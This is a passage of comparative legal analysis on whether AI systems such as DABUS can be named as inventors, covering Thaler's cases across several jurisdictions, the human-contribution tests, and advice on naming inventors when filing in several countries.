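South Africa granted the patent without substantive examination. The Artificial Inventor Project points out that the office there does check formalities, including the inventor's name. But Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* notes that the office does not examine what an international application says about inventorship. Nobody in South Africa seems to have decided whether a machine can be an inventor, so the grant gives courts elsewhere no reasoning to follow.

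### The reasons for requiring a human

The US court relied mainly on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual", a word the Supreme Court had already interpreted, in a case about a different statute, as normally meaning a human being. The Patent Act also refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" and requires a signed oath or declaration. The court found this text clear enough to decide the case, and dismissed Thaler's arguments about encouraging innovation as speculative.

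A Chinese court can't rely on the equivalent word, 个人 ("individual"), in the same way, because it appears in CNIPA's Guidelines, not in a statute.

The UK Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, a test similar to China's Rule 14, which requires a creative contribution. The UK Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of the case that DABUS had devised both inventions, as Thaler claimed, but ruled against him because the Act requires the deviser to be a person.

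In the UK case, the High Court had also reasoned that only a human mind could come up with something that was not obvious. The Court of Appeal did not adopt this argument, because the test for obviousness depends on what an imaginary skilled person would do, not on how the real inventor thought. China's Supreme People's Court separated inventorship from inventive step in much the same way in the proxalutamide case.

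The decisions closest to CNIPA's rest on legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and duties. In 2021 the EPO's Legal Board of Appeal held that an applicant names the inventor mainly to establish and protect the inventor's rights, which a machine cannot have. The Indian Patent Office reasoned that an inventor must be able to hold patent rights, transfer them and make legal declarations. The Seoul Administrative Court also relied on legal capacity and said it had seen no evidence of an AI system that could act without algorithms or data from humans.

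Abroad as in China, a lack of legal capacity doesn't fully explain why an inventor must be human, because companies have legal capacity too. The Seoul court said that in principle only natural persons can be inventors, and that a company's capacity is limited. The EPO can point to a rule requiring the inventor's family name and given names. Neither answer explains much, but both give the human requirement some basis beyond the ability to hold rights.

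Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a fuller explanation in *DABUS* (2024) that would also suit Chinese law. It held that being an inventor is partly a matter of fact, because someone has to find the technical solution, and partly a legal status that brings the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition. This answers Thaler's argument that naming an inventor only records where an invention came from.

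Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that argument in July 2021. He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, which can refer to a person or a machine, as "dishwasher" does. Nothing in the Australian Patents Act expressly excluded AI, and recognising DABUS as the inventor would not make it the owner. He also thought the meaning of "inventor" could develop as the meaning of "invention" had.

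The Full Federal Court reversed Justice Beach in April 2022. It read "inventor" together with the rules on who may receive a patent, which start with the inventor and then cover people whose rights come from the inventor. Earlier cases had assumed that an invention comes from a human mind, and the court held that patents reward human effort. The Chinese Patent Law also starts with the inventor, or the inventor's employer, when it allocates the right to apply for a patent. A Beijing judge who favored Justice Beach's reading of "inventor" would therefore face a similar obstacle.

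The decisions also differ on whether the lack of a human inventor is a formal defect in the application or makes the invention itself unpatentable. The EPO's Legal Board agreed with Thaler that European patent law does not limit patentable inventions to those made by humans, but he still had to name an inventor with legal capacity. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court held that the Patent Act protects only inventions made by a natural person. Its judgment became final on 4 March 2026, when the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software and the law.

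CNIPA's refusal was closer to the EPO's approach because it concerned who could be named as inventor. The Supreme People's Court moved towards Japan's position in its 2026 Opinions, which include an exception for inventions without a human contribution.

### Can Thaler name himself?

In the German case, Thaler offered four versions of the inventor's entry. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the first, which named DABUS, and the second, which named nobody. It also rejected the third, which named Thaler but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because this left unclear who the inventor was. The court accepted the fourth, which named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. It read those words as presenting DABUS as a means Thaler had used.

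The German court held that a person who significantly influenced the overall success can be the inventor, even if the applicant believes that AI made the main contribution. It reasoned that no known system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so an applicant could find someone to name. The court did not decide whether Thaler had invented the container, because the German patent office does not check this during the application.

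Daria Kim, an academic whose commentary WIPO summarises, criticises the court for requiring a human inventor without asking whether Thaler was one. The criticism is fair if applicants treat the ruling as a guide to how much a person must do to count as an inventor. But the court only had to decide whether the entry on the form was acceptable.

The Swiss Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), or Federal Administrative Court, looked more closely at what Thaler had done. After a hearing, it asked him for further evidence, and he supplied a statement on how he had got DABUS to produce the invention. The Swiss patent office argued that merely owning an AI system did not make him an inventor. The court instead relied on the fact that he had trained and used DABUS and had recognised that the result was an invention. It ordered the office to continue examining the application with Thaler as the inventor,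 and the office did not appeal.

Thaler lost a 2025 case in England because of his own statements. Two days after the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023, he filed a form naming himself as the inventor in a later application. An attached statement still said that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and recognised that it was new, and that Thaler was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (September 2025), the High Court of Justice held that the form was "obviously defective".

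Thaler complained that being open about the AI had left him worse off. The judge agreed that an applicant who named himself and said nothing about AI would have met no objection. The UK office's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that this would have been true for Thaler. But the office could not ignore a statement that contradicted the form. The High Court of Justice refused permission to appeal in November 2025, and the Court of Appeal later refused it too.

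Thaler had a similar experience at the European Patent Office, in *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026). The Board of Appeal accepted that an applicant can in principle name a person for an invention developed with AI, because such inventions require some human input. But Thaler had again attached statements that DABUS conceived the invention. The wording that had worked in Germany failed too, partly because the EPO form he used was for applicants who were not the sole inventor. The Board refused to consider his final form, which named only him, because he could have filed it earlier and had twice declined to submit a new version at the previous stage.

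These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Of the four bodies, only the Swiss court decided that Thaler had contributed enough to be the inventor. The English judge and the EPO's Board both left that question open and ruled on what he had written in his filings.

No published Chinese decision deals with an owner who names himself in this way, so any answer for China is an inference from its rules. If Thaler had named himself from the start and said nothing more, CNIPA would probably have accepted the form at face value. The German wording would probably fail because it names an AI system in the inventor's entry. The English statement would be riskier still, because an examiner could treat Thaler's denial as evidence that he was not the inventor.

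Even without the denial, Thaler would have a weaker claim in China than in Switzerland. Owning DABUS would not help him under Rule 14, and although building and training it might, he says he did not design it to solve any particular problem or give it special data for these inventions. The proxalutamide judgment would not help him much either, because he attributes the solution to DABUS. To succeed, he would probably have to persuade a Chinese court that he did more than he has said.

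### How much must the person contribute?

The US appeals court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) addressed this in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), which replaced guidance from February 2024.

The USPTO's earlier guidance used the *Pannu* factors, a test for joint inventors that includes whether each person made a significant contribution. The USPTO now applies those factors only when several people worked on an invention. They don't apply when one person worked with an AI system, because there is no second person who could be a joint inventor.

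That person must have conceived the invention, which means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The person must know every feature of the claimed invention clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research or experimentation. The USPTO compares AI to laboratory equipment and accepts that it can generate ideas, but a human must still have conceived the invention.

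For someone working alone with AI, the new guidance looks stricter than the earlier guidance. A significant contribution to part of an invention might have been enough in 2024, but now that person must have conceived all of it. Examiners may still object less often. Rich and Borella (2025), on the US blog Patent Docs, describe the new guidance as a change of emphasis that encourages examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. But the case law has not changed, and a court would apply it if a competitor later challenged the patent.

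China's test seems easier to meet in one respect. A chemist who finds a new drug target but adopts an AI system's compound unchanged would probably be an inventor in China for having the original idea. In the United States, that idea might count only as a research plan. If the patent claims the compound itself, the chemist must have conceived its structure, but here the AI system supplied it.

The chemist could reply that conception happened later, when they read the system's output, tested the compound and understood that it worked. In a related argument summarised by WIPO, Ezinne Mirian Igbokwe notes that US law sometimes treats an invention in an unpredictable field as conceived only when an experiment succeeds, and suggests that this could help people who recognise the value of an AI system's output. This would help with the timing, but a court would still have to accept that understanding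 a finished solution counts as conceiving it, which the USPTO's guidance does not settle.

The chemist could also claim something closer to their own idea, such as a method of treating the disease by blocking the new target. US inventorship depends on what the patent claims, so a different claim could change who qualifies as an inventor. The claims mattered less in the proxalutamide case, where the court recognised Dr Guo as an inventor even though the company had narrowed the claims.

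Germany's test resembles China's here. The Federal Court of Justice excludes a contribution only if it did not influence the overall success or was made on another person's instructions. The contribution need not be inventive by itself, and the court does not take the claim apart to see which features were already known. The court left open whether owning a system, training it, starting a search or choosing among the results would be enough to make someone an inventor.

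According to the Swiss court's media release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person must contribute to the AI process and recognise that an invention exists. This is probably the easiest of these tests for someone who uses AI to meet. China seems to require more than Switzerland, because the contribution must be creative, but less than the United States, because one person need not have conceived every feature.

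### Filing one invention in several countries

Suppose the chemist's employer files first in China and then seeks patents in the United States and Europe. It will usually want the later applications to keep the first one's filing date, known as the priority date, because anything published in between could otherwise count against them. To allow this, the USPTO requires the earlier and later applications to share at least one human inventor, so it will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names only an AI system as inventor.

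A Chinese first filing that names the chemist meets this requirement, but a South African one that names only the AI system does not. If a foreign application names both a person and an AI system, the applicant can keep the priority date by listing only the person on the U.S. application.

The employer should therefore first check whether anyone meets the US test, since anyone who does will probably qualify in China and Germany too. However, an engineer who trained the model and recognised a good result might be an inventor in Switzerland but not in the United States. The employer may need to name different people in different countries, and if none of them conceived the invention, a US patent would be open to challenge even if the Swiss one was valid.

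How the employer describes the AI's role also matters. The German court allowed a note that Thaler had prompted DABUS, but his applications in England and at the EPO failed because he stated that DABUS conceived the invention. Describing accurately what the chemist did with the AI system is safer than stating generally that AI made the invention. If AI did make the invention, omitting that statement does not make the chemist an inventor.

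The employer should also settle the names early. Germany normally allows 15 months to name the inventor, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland allow 16. Thaler named himself in the United Kingdom only after years of litigation. By then he had also lost the benefit of his earlier filing date, so his own published application would probably have counted against the new one.
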